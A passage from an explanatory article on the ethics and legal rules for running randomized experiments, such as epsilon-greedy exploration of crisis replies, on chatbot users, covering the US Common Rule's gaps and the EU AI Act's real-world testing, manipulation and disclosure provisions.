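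Turning off exploration doesn't prove that the standard reply is good, so there is still some case for experimenting. If the standard crisis reply is harmful, leaving it untested harms all 1,000 people instead of 75. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, 2019) argues that health systems and similar organizations often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn what their practices do. That argument doesn't justify uniform random draws in a commercial product, but it is a reason to run a proper trial of crisis replies, in which clinicians choose the options, people agree in advance where possible, and someone follows up on what happened to them.

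### What the law requires

In the United States, the Common Rule, the main set of rules on research with human subjects, does not cover most company experiments. It requires review by an ethics board and usually informed consent, but it applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it generally does not cover a company that tests chatbot replies with its own money. Federal rules on drugs and medical devices can apply regardless of who funds the research, so a company that tests a chatbot as a medical device may need board approval and patients' consent. Maryland extends the Common Rule to all human-subject research in the state.

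An experiment with a university partner can still fall outside the rules. Two of the three researchers on the Facebook study had academic posts, but Cornell University decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data itself. Meyer and colleagues note that institutions also often classify studies like the hospital checklist test as "quality improvement" instead of research, which exempts them from review and consent. Even when the rules apply, boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials that would otherwise be impracticable, as Vogt and colleagues point out.

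The EU's AI Act regulates some tests directly, whether or not the company receives public money. Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026, cover real-world testing of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. High-risk uses include grading students, selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. The developer must get the authorities' approval for a testing plan and may test for up to six months, extendable once by another six. Except in some law-enforcement cases, participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output, which is easy with a provisional exam grade but harder with a message to a distressed person, since it can't be taken back once read.

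An ordinary support chatbot isn't on the list, so its operator needs no consent under these articles. Two other provisions of the Act can apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Since August 2026, providers must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither provision requires a company to tell users that it picked a reply at random.

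Articles 60 and 61 also fit ε-greedy poorly, because they treat testing as a phase that ends before launch, whereas ε-greedy keeps experimenting for as long as the product runs. For high-risk systems that keep learning after launch, a separate article requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it, along with most other obligations for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027.
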